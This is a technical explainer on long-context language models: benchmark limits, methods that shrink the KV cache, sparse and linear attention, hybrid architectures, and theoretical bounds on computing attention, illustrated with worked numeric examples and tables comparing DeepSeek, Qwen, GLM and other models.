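A high needle score predicts less about a model's other abilities than it seems to. *ATLAS* (2026), a proposal for broader tests, notes that abilities such as retrieval, aggregation and reasoning over several steps can differ sharply within the same model. The models Yen and colleagues tested scored similarly on finding facts but differed widely on everything else. A low needle score is more informative, because a model that can't find a clause can't apply it either. The lawyer with the million-token case file could reasonably trust Astra to find the site manager's letter, but its MRCR score is weak evidence that it would notice that the contract clause overrides the letter, or count the 140 complaints correctly.

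The format of a test can change the result. StateBench presented the same sequences in six formats. Small models were nearly perfect on constant values laid out like RULER's tasks, but close to chance when the same values appeared as spreadsheet cells. Developers therefore need to test a model on spreadsheets to know how well it will read them.

The tests understate what models can do in one respect. Most of them require the model to answer from its context alone, but an agent can write a short program to count entries or follow swaps, as the recursive language models did with long lists. For such an agent, a poor counting score matters mainly when recognizing the items takes judgment and no program can do it.

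In other respects they are too kind. A needle test always contains a needle, so it can't show what a model does when the answer is missing. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 made up answers to nearly three quarters of the questions about things that didn't exist, according to *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*

Needle tests also don't measure whether models notice missing text. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test described on Simon Willison's blog, models had to compare a text with a copy that had parts removed and identify what was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning, scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems, but 30.9 on code changes from GitHub. The inputs averaged only about 5,000 tokens. Attention may be badly suited to this task because a missing line has no key for a query to match. The tested models are more than a year old, but the task is common in practice,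 such as when a lawyer checks which standard clause a contract lacks.

The tests also lack documents that change over time. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) audited tests of document reading and found none that spread the documents over several sessions or checked whether a model uses the newer of two conflicting versions. Agents constantly face conflicting versions. In the online shop example, the history contains `checkout.py` both before and after the edit, and only the later version is current. StateBench comes closest to testing this with its replaced values, which strong models handle well. But each of its changes is a single line in a regular format, while a revised contract can contain a new paragraph that never mentions the one it replaces.

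## How has the memory needed for a long context been cut?

Meta's Llama 1 65B, released in February 2023, would need about 2.6 TB of KV cache to hold a million tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, needs 890 MB. As three.dev sets out, the cache for one token is four numbers multiplied together:

bytes per token = entries per token × layers that store them × numbers per entry × bytes per number

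Each token adds one entry to the cache of every layer. Llama 1 65B has 80 layers of width 8,192 with 64 heads each, according to *From Words to Watts* (2023), so each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. An entry therefore holds 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 2,621,440 bytes per token across all 80 layers.

The table shows the same calculation for later models, using their published dimensions.

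| Model | Entries per token | Layers that store them | Numbers per entry | Bytes per number | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | 1 | 80 | 16,384 | 2 | 2.62 TB |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 1 | 80 | 2,048 | 2 | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 1 | 61 | 576 | 2 | 70.3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 1 | 61 | 704 | 1.12 | 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 0.132 | 41 | 636 | 1.01 | 3.5 GB |
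| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 0.625 | 4 | 640 | 0.556 | 890 MB |

*The last three rows include a key for the indexer, the small component that chooses which earlier tokens sparse attention will use. Fractions are averages over a model's layers.*

(three.dev gives 2.5 TB for Llama 1 and 68.6 GB for DeepSeek-V3 because it counts in binary units.) The cache shrank about 2,900-fold from the first row to the last. Smaller entries cut it by a factor of 26, storing it in fewer layers by 20, lower precision by 3.6, and merging tokens by 1.6.

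### Sharing keys and values among heads

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and one value for each token but keep their own queries. Llama 2 70B has 64 heads in eight groups, so it stores eight keys and eight values for each token, where Llama 1 stored 64 of each. When the model processes "banks" in "Rivers burst their banks", the eight heads in a group compare their different queries with the same key for "Rivers". They can therefore give "Rivers" different weights, but they all receive the same value from it. The number of comparisons stays the same.

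An earlier design from 2019 went further and gave all the heads a single key and value. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, compared the designs on T5 XXL, a Google model. They averaged the key and value tables of the heads in each group, then trained the model for another 5% of its original training. These are its average scores on seven tests of summarization, translation and question answering:

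| Model | Key-value heads | Average score | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL | one for each head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| T5 XXL | 8 | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| T5 XXL | 1 | 46.6 | 0.24 |
| T5 Large, a smaller model | one for each head | 46.0 | 0.37 |

Eight groups of heads kept nearly all of the quality and most of the speed. A single shared head lost more quality. When the researchers trained T5 Large that way from scratch, training was unstable, and the models failed completely after tuning for tasks with long inputs. The longest inputs in the main comparison were 2,048 tokens, so that comparison shows little about finding facts in a long document. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) also compares the designs and reports that grouped heads did about as well as separate ones on most tasks and better than a single shared head on average.

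### Storing a compressed vector

DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each layer, and storing a separate key and value for each head would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. The model instead uses multi-head latent attention, which multiplies the token's numbers by a learned table to produce a list of 512 numbers, and stores that list. Other learned tables can expand the list into a key and a value for each head.

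Suppose the stored list is (3, 1). One head's table might turn a list (a, b) into the key (a + b, a − b), which is (4, 2), and another's into (2a, b), which is (6, 1). If the first head's query is (1, 2), its score is 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. The model can get the same score without building the key. Because 1 × (a + b) + 2 × (a − b) = 3a − b, it can convert the query once to (3, −1) and compare that with the stored list, which gives 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) describes this shortcut, which lets the model read the small lists from memory during decode without writing out the full keys.

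The shortcut doesn't work with the usual way of encoding positions, which rotates each key after it is expanded. DeepSeek-V3 therefore stores 64 more numbers per token, shared by all heads, to carry the position, which brings the total to 576.

The drawback is that each comparison in decode now multiplies 576 pairs of numbers instead of 128. Memory reads usually limit decode more than arithmetic does, so this is a good trade. The model also loses whatever doesn't fit into the 512 numbers, although it can learn during training what to keep. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes quality as comparable to separate heads. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the cache as 70 KB per token, compared with 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped heads.

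The new format saves memory only if the serving software supports it. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that software which reserves space for separate attention heads can serve only 15 DeepSeek-V3 requests at once on H100 GPUs, instead of 104.

### Using fewer bits

DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 store most of each entry in 8 bits per number instead of 16, and keep 16 bits only for the 64 numbers that carry the position. V4.1-Flash stores all of its long-range cache in 4 bits, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

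Four bits can represent only 0 and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The software therefore divides the numbers into groups of 16 and stores a one-byte scale for each group. If the largest number in a group is 3.0, a scale of 0.5 turns it into 6. A 2.3 in the same group becomes 4.6, which rounds to 4, and the model later reads it back as 2.0. A 0.1 becomes 0.2, which rounds to 0. Each group takes nine bytes instead of 32.

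DeepSeek reduced the harm by applying the same rounding during the later stages of training, so the model could adapt to it, and reports only marginal losses. It kept 8 bits for the cache of the most recent tokens, which was more sensitive to rounding.

### Merging several tokens into one entry

The DeepSeek-V4 models merge neighboring tokens into shared entries. Layers where each entry stands for four tokens mostly alternate with layers where each stands for 128. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and the model merges these lists by taking a weighted sum at each position. Every number has its own weight, so different tokens can dominate different positions. This loses less information than a plain average, but each 128-token entry still has only 512 numbers.

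*DeepSeek-V4* describes two remedies. The layers that merge only four tokens keep more detail, and every layer also stores unmerged entries for the latest 128 tokens. This local window takes a few megabytes per conversation however long the text is, so the table above leaves it out.

V4 also brought back a wider version of the single shared head from 2019. All of a layer's heads use the same list of 512 numbers for each entry, and that list serves as both key and value.

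V4.1-Flash merges far less than V4. Some of its layers merge pairs of tokens and the rest don't merge. It still stores fewer entries because most of its layers store none. Across the whole model, it stores about 2.5 entries per token, compared with 5.4 in V4-Flash.

### Sharing one cache across layers

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. The first two use only the local window. Of the other 38, only layers 3, 9, 15 and 21 produce a long-range cache. Each of the remaining 34 layers reads the most recent of these caches, using its own queries and its own local window.

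The 890 bytes follow from these dimensions. Three of the four layers store an entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which gives 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. An entry has 512 four-bit numbers and 32 bytes of scales, or 288 bytes. The indexer's key adds 128 four-bit numbers and 4 bytes of scales, or 68 bytes, to each entry. The total per token is 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes.

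Layers that share a cache read slightly outdated information. If the 11th layer identifies "banks" as riverbanks, the 12th, 13th and 14th layers still read the ninth layer's entry for "banks", unless the word is within the last 128 tokens.

Other developers use different methods to reduce the number of layers that store the whole context. Half of the layers in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b keep only a fixed window of recent tokens, and 45 of the 60 layers in Qwen3.5 keep a running summary of fixed size. Those layers can't look up individual old tokens, so the remaining layers have to do it.

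### The causal encoder-decoder

DeepSeek calls the lower 20 layers a causal encoder and the upper 20 a decoder ("causal" means that each token still uses only earlier tokens). The 21st layer supplies the upper half's cache because its input is the encoder's final output. Prefill can therefore build the decoder's long-range keys and values directly from that output, without running the decoder over the whole input.

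For a 100,000-token prompt, the encoder processes every token, and the decoder then processes only the last 128, to fill its local windows, before the model starts to write. Prefill uses about 8 billion active parameters per token, compared with 16 billion in decode, which suits agents because they read far more tokens than they write.

The local windows in the decoder are approximate. Each layer's window depends on the window of the layer below, so filling all 20 exactly would take the last 2,560 tokens (20 × 128). DeepSeek found that using only the last 128 barely affected the answers, and it simulated this shortcut during training. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* describes tests by the developers of SGLang, a program for running models. The shortcut made prefill 1.37 to 1.56 times faster on prompts of 8,000 tokens. The model solved competition mathematics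 problems in 453 of 480 attempts both with and without the shortcut, but those problems are short, so the result is only weak evidence about long documents.

The clearest evidence on long inputs comes from a copy of DeepSeek's model card in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench v2, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for the larger V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash and trained on more text. It scored ten points higher than V4-Flash on a coding test and twelve points higher on a test of factual knowledge, but only half a point higher on LongBench v2. The smaller cache may have reduced its ability to use long inputs, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure. DeepSeek warns in its report that selection errors and approximate windows could still cause failures in cases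 it hasn't tested.

### Keeping conversations on disk

Services can move idle caches from GPU memory to disks, which are much cheaper, but the caches must be small enough to store in bulk and load quickly. The 500,000-token history of the earlier agent session, which took 164 GB in the 70-billion-parameter model, would take 445 MB in V4.1-Flash. At 10 GB a second, the larger cache would load from storage in 16 seconds and the smaller one in less than a twentieth of a second.

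The local windows are small while a conversation is active, but a service that saves them after every turn accumulates many copies. In V4, they took up nearly half of the disk cache, although users rarely needed them after the first few minutes. Without them, the service had to recompute 128 tokens for every layer, about 5,500 tokens in V4-Flash, which DeepSeek considered too much computation.

For V4.1-Flash, the service keeps the windows in the machines' ordinary memory for a few minutes and never writes them to disk. If a user returns later, it recomputes the last 128 tokens, which restores the windows only approximately. The long-range cache stays on disk for at least 72 hours, so a developer who comes back the next morning doesn't pay for a new prefill. The stored cache is about an eighth as large as V4-Flash's, because leaving out the windows nearly halves the disk space and the long-range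 cache is a quarter of its former size.

DeepSeek (2026) presents the smaller cache as a way to make cached text cheaper for agents. At 890 bytes per token, the 502 TB that Arya and colleagues estimated for Deep Research's open sessions would shrink to about 1.4 TB, which would fit on five Rubin GPUs instead of about 1,700. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model's capacity now depends on the size of the parameters and the number of simultaneous requests. The parameters take up 511 GB.

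### Dropping entries

All of these methods require a model built or retrained for them. Eviction works on an existing model. When the cache exceeds a set size, the software deletes the entries that seem least useful, often those that have received the least attention so far.

In "Rivers burst their banks", "their" had a weight of only 0.03 when the model processed "banks". Deleting "their" would change the result only slightly, from (7.6, 2.4) to (7.9, 2.1), while deleting "Rivers" would change it to (3.3, 6.7) and lose the meaning. A word with a low weight can therefore be deleted safely for this query, but a later query may need it. If the lawyer's case file is in the cache, the contract clause on variations may get little attention while the model reads 2,000 letters. If the software deletes the clause and the lawyer then asks who pays for the new roof, the model can't find it unless the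 application sends the contract again.

Some methods try to predict which entries later queries will need. One has the model write a few trial tokens from a reduced cache, then uses their queries to rescore all the prompt's entries. *EchoKV* (2026) points out that if the first reduction removed a passage needed for the answer, the model writes the trial tokens without access to it. Their queries are then less likely to score that passage highly, and the second round may remove it too. *EchoKV* adds a correction step, which helped most when the evidence was spread over several passages. Its average over 16 tasks was about the same as the older method's.

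*MomentKV* (Li, Li and Lan, 2026) found another reason why deletion does damage. The deleted entries often contain information that is almost unrelated to what remains, so giving the remaining entries more weight can't make up for the loss. The method keeps a small running summary of the deleted entries and uses it to estimate what they would have contributed. In tests on two small models, it beat the other eviction methods at every cache size, most clearly at the smallest. A summary can preserve the general effect of many entries, but probably not an exact date or amount.

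*Make Each Token Count* (2026) reports that in some settings, evicting little-used entries gave better accuracy than keeping the full cache, which fits the evidence that irrelevant tokens dilute attention. *Random Attention* (2026) cites evaluations in which eviction did more harm to long chains of reasoning than to answers about long texts.

Lower precision makes every cache entry slightly less accurate, while eviction removes some entries entirely. Sparse attention ignores most entries but leaves them in the cache. For each new token, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses at most 512 long-range entries in a layer, and later tokens can still use the entries it skips.

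## Can a model skip most of the comparisons, and what does it lose?

Sparse attention works in two steps. A small component called the indexer gives each earlier entry in the cache a rough score, and the attention heads then compare the new token only with the highest-scoring entries. In the "Rivers burst their banks" example, the query of "banks" had scores of 3, 1, 0 and 2 with the four words. If the indexer keeps only "Rivers" and "banks", the two with the highest scores, their weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The result changes from (7.6, 2.4) to (8.7, 1.3), which still comes mostly from "Rivers".

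With four words this saves nothing, because the rough scoring takes about as much computation as it avoids. With a million tokens and 512 chosen entries, the second step shrinks about 2,000-fold, and most of the remaining computation goes to choosing the entries.

### From DeepSeek Sparse Attention to DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek introduced its version in September 2025, in an experimental model that led to DeepSeek-V3.2. The indexer stores a key of 128 numbers for each token. For each new token, it computes 64 small queries and compares them with each earlier token's key. It counts negative results as zero and takes a weighted sum of the rest to give each earlier token a score. The attention heads then read only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

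Ordinary training can't teach an indexer to choose well, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the list unchanged. DeepSeek therefore first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on about 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the weights that full attention produced. It then switched the model to sparse attention and trained all of it further. The experimental model and its full-attention predecessor scored within about two points of each other on DeepSeek's published tests. The comparison is fair because DeepSeek trained both models in nearly the same way, but most of the tests have short inputs.

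Some layers in DeepSeek-V4 merge every four tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000 entries to score at a million tokens. V4-Pro reads the 1,024 highest-scoring entries and V4-Flash the top 512, along with a local window of the last 128 tokens. The window is necessary partly because a token can't use the merged entry for its own group of four, which may include later tokens. Other layers merge every 128 tokens, which leaves only about 7,800 entries per million tokens, so the heads can read them all without an indexer.

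The published dimensions of V4-Flash show how much each step costs. These are the operations in one layer for one new token, with a million tokens in context:

| Step | Entries compared | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention with the same heads, for comparison | 1,000,000 | 131 billion |
| Layer merging 4 tokens: indexer | 250,000 | 4.1 billion |
| Layer merging 4 tokens: attention | 640 | 0.08 billion |
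| Layer merging 128 tokens: attention | 7,940 | 1.0 billion |

The indexer does about 49 times as many operations as the attention it serves. DeepSeek runs the indexer with 4-bit numbers, so each operation takes less compute, but the indexer still accounts for most of the compute.

For the whole model, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token at a million tokens and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro activates more parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its cache. Both computation figures give less weight to low-precision operations. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the reduction compared with full attention is larger.

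DeepSeek also reports that V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests, and that its base version beat V3.2's on long inputs. These results show that a model with sparse attention can use a million tokens well. Because the models also differ in size and training data, we can't tell from these results what a model loses by skipping comparisons.

### How many entries does a token need?

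Kubicek and colleagues measured the loss more directly with Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They computed full attention at 128,000 tokens, then let each token use only the entries that had received the most weight, plus the latest 512 tokens and the first four. (Many heads put spare weight on the first few tokens of a text.) With 512 chosen entries, each token attended to 0.8% of the context, and the model kept 98% of its accuracy on RULER, the 13 long-context tasks described earlier. Sixteen chosen entries were enough to find a single needle.

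The choice in this experiment was perfect because the researchers already knew the full result. The experiment suggests that a trained model concentrates its attention on very few tokens, so a good indexer would lose little. Accuracy fell first on finding a needle among many look-alikes and on listing the most frequent words in a text. Like the lawyer's question about complaints, those tasks need information from many places. Merged entries cover more text, but in V4-Flash 512 of them still cover only 2,048 tokens, while the 140 letters that complain about late payment contain 70,000. The model will miss some of the evidence unless it gathers it over many layers and output tokens.

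Skipping comparisons can also help, since irrelevant tokens take attention weight from relevant ones. In *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens*, Mao, Li and Fox (2026) inserted a special token after each chunk of text and trained the model to reach earlier chunks only through these tokens, so the tokens came to summarize their chunks. To answer a question, the model scores the summaries and reads only the chunks that match best. On questions with retrieved passages, this model beat a full-attention model with the same extra training by more than 5.7 points.

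How the indexer groups tokens also matters, because averaging the keys of neighboring tokens can hide a single relevant one, and the indexer may then pass over the group. Kubicek and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same data, with about 2,560 entries per token in each sparse version. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 34.7 on RULER. Two methods that choose blocks of 64 consecutive tokens scored 19.2 and 14.6, and a sliding window of recent tokens scored 3.0. Their own method, which groups tokens by similarity, scored 32.2. The models have only half a billion parameters, so all the scores are low, but the comparison isolates the effect of the attention method better than comparisons between commercial models do.

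### When the indexer becomes the bottleneck

In prefill, the indexer has to select entries for every token. If it scores all the earlier entries each time, its work grows with the square of the input length, as in full attention. Merging four tokens into one entry divides that work by four, but the growth is still quadratic.

In a sparse attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, an indexer chooses which tokens to attend to. At ten million tokens, the indexer took 98% of the layer's prefill time. Kubicek and colleagues calculated that if the indexer took no time, the layer would run 58 times faster in prefill and 8.9 times faster in decode.

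DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to select the entries it attends to less often. Some layers reuse the list that an earlier layer selected, while others select a new one by scoring the same stored keys with their own queries. In the upper half of the model, later indexers score only a pool of candidates selected by an earlier indexer. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the computation for each output token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. The risk is that one poor selection affects several layers.

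Latent Sparse Attention, the method that Kubicek and colleagues propose, makes each choice cheaper. It works in these steps:

1. It shortens each key to 64 numbers and adds up the keys of every four neighboring tokens.
2. Within each stretch of 512 tokens, it repeatedly merges the most similar keys until 64 groups remain, with about eight tokens in each. It stores the average key of each group.
3. A new token compares one short query with these averages, opens the best-matching groups, and collects up to 4,096 tokens from them.
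4. The attention heads read those tokens in full, plus the latest 512 and the first four.

Tokens in a group don't have to be neighbors, so a relevant word isn't averaged with an unrelated sentence. The researchers added the method to finished models by training only the parts that shorten the keys and queries, using 352 million tokens.

On GLM-5.3-Flash at ten million tokens, one attention layer ran 22.7 times faster in prefill and 4.6 times faster in decode than with the model's own sparse attention. At a million tokens, prefill was 3.5 times faster. The search still scores every group, about 1.25 million at ten million tokens, which is half the number of four-token blocks GLM's indexer scores. Most of the gain must therefore come from each comparison taking less compute.

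A whole model gains much less than one layer, because its other layers run no faster. The table gives the seconds that one request waited for its first token on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs:

| Model | Input | Full attention | Sparse attention, blocks of four | Latent Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1M | | 18 | 17 |
| | 10M | | 452 | 202 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1M | 65 | 28 | 43 |
| | 10M | 4,582 | 571 | 498 |

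*The last column, and the sparse times for Qwen, are calculated from the published speedups.*

At a million tokens, ordinary sparse attention did as well as the new method or better. The new method is worth using only at lengths that no leading model yet accepts. Even at those lengths, most of the time saved on Qwen came from using any kind of sparse attention, which cut the wait from 76 minutes to about ten.

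Kubicek and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on knowledge, math and reasoning tests. On RULER at ten million tokens, Qwen scored 63.9 with the new method and 59.9 with full attention. With the new method, GLM scored within three points of what it scored with its own attention up to a million tokens, but as much as eight points lower at two to five million. These long tests used only 20 prompts per task.

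Their other test, PaperTrail, resembles a literature search, with invented results hidden among hundreds of real scientific papers. In one case, an invented paper introduces a method called AlloKV with an exponent of 0.43. A later one renames it SuBA and corrects the exponent to 0.61, but some papers keep citing the old value. At ten million tokens, GLM answered more than 90% of the questions that needed one paper. On questions that linked two papers, the new method scored 56.7, compared with 76.7 for GLM's own attention. No model or method scored above 19 on questions that linked three or more. Skipped comparisons therefore explain only part of the failure to connect facts, since full attention fails at it too.

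### Searching a tree

To avoid quadratic growth, an indexer has to stop scoring every group for every query. It can do this by building a tree, combining similar groups into larger ones until a few thousand remain at the top. For each query, the software scores the top level, keeps the best matches, scores only the groups inside them, and repeats this down the tree. With the settings Kubicek and colleagues used, a query at ten million tokens would require scoring roughly 50,000 group averages instead of 1.25 million. Doubling the input adds only a fraction of a level to the tree.

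In practice the tree helps only at extreme lengths. In decode, it overtakes the flat search only from about five million tokens, because the GPU has to finish one level before starting the next, which wastes much of its capacity when it serves a single request. In prefill, the researchers expect the tree to overtake the flat search only beyond ten million tokens. The tree can also lose accuracy, because a wrong choice near the top excludes everything under the branches it skips. On GLM, it scored 55.8 on RULER at ten million tokens, compared with 66.8 for the flat search.

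*Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces that risk by keeping a summary of each branch the search skips. Each parent in the search tree stands for 16 consecutive entries, and each step down opens the best 256. The attention heads then attend to the exact tokens at the bottom and the summaries of everything skipped, so no part of the text drops out completely. The method also renumbers positions among the candidates, so a query and a key are never more than 4,095 positions apart in the new numbering, even in a text of two million tokens.

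A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens and tested at a million. It scored 60.5 on RULER while reading about 1% of the context. The best alternative scored 40.0, and full attention with a common method of extending position encodings to longer inputs scored 1.6. At 524,000 tokens, prefill was 3.2 times faster than with full attention, and decode was 3.8 times faster. A score of 60.5 is far from reliable, but the result suggests that a model can learn to use long texts without training on them.

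Zyphra, an American AI company, has a similar tree. Millidge (2026) reports in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* that adding it to an existing model takes a billion tokens of training, and that accuracy held with trees of up to six levels. Millidge also claims that it could extend contexts to hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, but bases this on a model of its running time and did not test those lengths.

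A model can also skip comparisons without searching its history. Fu, Wang and Li (2026), in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, send each token to only some of a layer's heads, for example 8 of 32, and each head stores only the tokens sent to it. In that example, each head stores about a quarter of the text and the layer compares a new token with the tokens in only eight heads, so it makes about a sixteenth of the comparisons that 32 heads with full histories would make. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length, and the largest model in these tests has 1.2 billion parameters.

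### Keeping a running summary

In linear attention, each head keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, called the state, instead of storing individual tokens. The head writes every token's key and value into this table and reads the table with each query, so the millionth token takes the same amount of computation as the tenth.

For example, suppose the state is two numbers and each value is a single number. To store the value 10 under the key (1, 0), the model multiplies the key by the value and adds the result to the state. Storing 4 under the key (0, 1) in the same way makes the state (10, 4). A query of (1, 0) then gives 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10, the value stored under that key.

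Now a third token arrives with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5. The simplest form of linear attention adds their product, (3, 4), to the state, which becomes (13, 8). The query (1, 0) then returns 13 instead of 10.

Gated DeltaNet, a more recent form that Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, first computes what the state already returns for the new key, which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2. It then writes only the difference between 5 and 9.2. The state becomes (7.48, 0.64), and the new key returns exactly 5, but the query (1, 0) now returns 7.48. A state of two numbers can hold two unrelated facts, and under either rule, adding a third changes what the state returns for them.

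The correction is very useful when a value changes. If a later token has the same key as an earlier one, Gated DeltaNet replaces the old value, while the simple rule returns the sum of the two. This may be why small models with linear attention tracked changing variables so well in StateBench.

State-space models, the best known of which is Mamba (2023), also carry a fixed-size state from token to token. They shrink the old state by an amount that depends on the current token, then add new information. Gated DeltaNet combines this shrinking with the correction rule.

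Real states are much larger than two numbers. In the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations, a state of 128 × 128 numbers for each of the 64 heads would take 2.1 MB per layer, as much memory as the cached keys and values of 512 tokens. The state stays that size however long the text is, so it can hold the general course of a million-token case file but not every date in it.

Converting a finished model to linear attention seems to work badly. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Gervais (2026) compared converted models with a much simpler change, letting each token read only a window of recent tokens and the first few tokens of the text. The window needed no extra training and did as well or better on various tasks. It scored two to ten times higher on needle tests and a test of reasoning over long texts, even though a sliding window can't look up anything that has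 left it. Gervais suggests that linear attention probably needs training from scratch or much longer retraining.

### Evo 2 and long DNA sequences

Biology gave designers a strong reason to build models that don't depend on full attention. In 2025 the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, which they trained on about 9.3 trillion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. It reads up to a million bases at once. Each base is one token, so the input isn't shortened by packing several bases into a token. Merging them is risky because a change to a single base can cause a disease.

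DNA also has dependencies over very long distances. One of the switches that control the human gene SHH, which helps shape the limbs, is about a million bases away from the gene. That distance is only about a three-thousandth of the human genome.

Most layers of Evo 2 use a form of convolution, which combines each token with earlier ones through learned filters instead of comparing every pair. The rest use attention. The developers reported that on sequences of a million bases, this design trained up to three times as fast as an optimized model with attention in every layer. The model also found a 100-base sequence hidden in a million bases, but this needle test doesn't show that it has learned how a distant switch affects a gene.

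### Hybrids, and one return to full attention

Evo 2 is a hybrid, and so are several of the language models that use linear attention. Most layers keep a cheap running summary, and a few can look up individual tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes one from Alibaba with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention. Before settling on this design, the Qwen team trained three versions of a model with 25 billion parameters and compared their average scores on nine tests:

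| Design | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 49.9 |
| Sliding window in three of four layers | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet in three of four layers | 53.8 |

The hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests. All nine use short inputs and cover general knowledge, math and code, so the gain is weak evidence of how the hybrid handles long documents, where the team reports that the periodic full-attention layers are particularly important.

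Late in training, the team replaced those remaining layers with sparse attention. The indexer scores small blocks of tokens by their average key, and it was trained on sequences of 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, a sparse layer ran 7.6 times faster than full attention in prefill and 4.9 times faster in decode. Like the 22.7-fold gain on GLM, these speedups are for the attention operation alone.

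MiniMax, another Chinese developer, moved away from linear attention. Its MiniMax-01 model, released in January 2025, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers and had a window of four million tokens. MiniMax-M2, released that October, used full attention in every layer. A team member explained in a blog post that hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the usual tests but, at larger scale, were worse at reasoning that connects several facts. The post added that finding such weaknesses takes expensive tests on large models, and that serving software worked better with full attention, including for features such as prompt caching.

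Alibaba also found a problem that appeared only late in training. A version of its hybrid without position encoding in the full-attention layers looked just as good during the main training, but after the later training stages it was much more likely to keep writing without stopping.

Full attention has since become compute-heavy for MiniMax too, and it took up most of the prefill time in Sanovar and Taneja's longest test of MiniMax M2.5. In June 2026 the company's researchers published their own sparse attention method. Sparse attention keeps every token's key and value, so a model can still look up an exact date or name. It is probably the safer choice for a developer worried about missed connections.

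### What theory rules out

No known method computes full attention exactly in much less than quadratic time for every possible input, and probably none exists. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that no such method exists, even if small errors are allowed, provided that a standard conjecture called the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. The conjecture is about puzzles in which many yes-or-no variables have to satisfy a list of conditions, and it says that for hard enough puzzles, no method is substantially faster than trying every combination.

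A matching problem links the conjecture to attention. Suppose a thousand volunteers and a thousand drivers each mark every day with 1 if they are busy and 0 if they are free, and we want to know whether any volunteer and driver are never busy on the same day. Computer scientists have shown that if someone could always answer such questions much faster than by checking every pair, the conjecture would be false.

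Attention can answer the question if the volunteers' lists are the queries, the drivers' lists are the keys, and the scores are multiplied by −20. Attention raises e to each score, so a pair with no clash (score 0) becomes 1 and a pair with one clash (score −20) becomes about 0.000000002. An extra key with a fixed score of −10 then gets nearly all the weight for a volunteer who clashes with every driver, and almost none for a volunteer who fits with at least one. A fast way to compute attention would therefore be a fast way to solve the matching problem.

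Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that a method can approximate attention in almost linear time if the entries of the queries and keys stay small. Once the entries grow past a threshold that rises very slowly with the length of the input, the same conjecture rules out any method substantially faster than quadratic. Long contexts push models toward large scores, because a relevant token needs a higher score to keep its share of the weight among more tokens.

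The proofs concern worst-case inputs, and real text is much easier. Large scores concentrate the weight on a few tokens, as in the experiment where 512 entries preserved nearly all the accuracy. Finding those tokens is as hard as the matching problem in the worst case, but in trained models related tokens tend to have similar keys, which is why clusters work. A model can also adapt to sparse attention during training. Its output doesn't have to match that of full attention exactly, as long as the answers are right.

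Linear attention stores what it has read in a state of fixed size, which can take only a fixed number of values. There are more possible long texts than that, so some different texts must produce the same state, and from then on the model can't distinguish them. This limit doesn't depend on any conjecture.

### Subquadratic's four-million-token model

Subquadratic, the American startup that released SubQ Savant on December 2, 2026, claims to have eliminated the quadratic growth in the indexer's computation. It says the computation needed to choose tokens and attend to them grows in proportion to the input. By its figures, one attention layer during prefill needs 23 times less computation than full attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times less at four million. Savant produces its first token after 10.28 seconds at a million tokens and 45.00 seconds at four million, a 4.4-fold increase that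 fits nearly linear growth. With full attention, the time would grow about 16-fold. The company's *SubQ Savant* page lists the model at 10 cents per million input tokens.

Savant averaged 92.6% across 13 RULER tasks at four million tokens, so it must have scored above zero on every one. The models Kubicek and colleagues tested at ten million tokens scored 5 or less on three of the tasks. The lengths differ too much for a direct comparison, but Savant's result would be a clear advance if outside tests confirm it.

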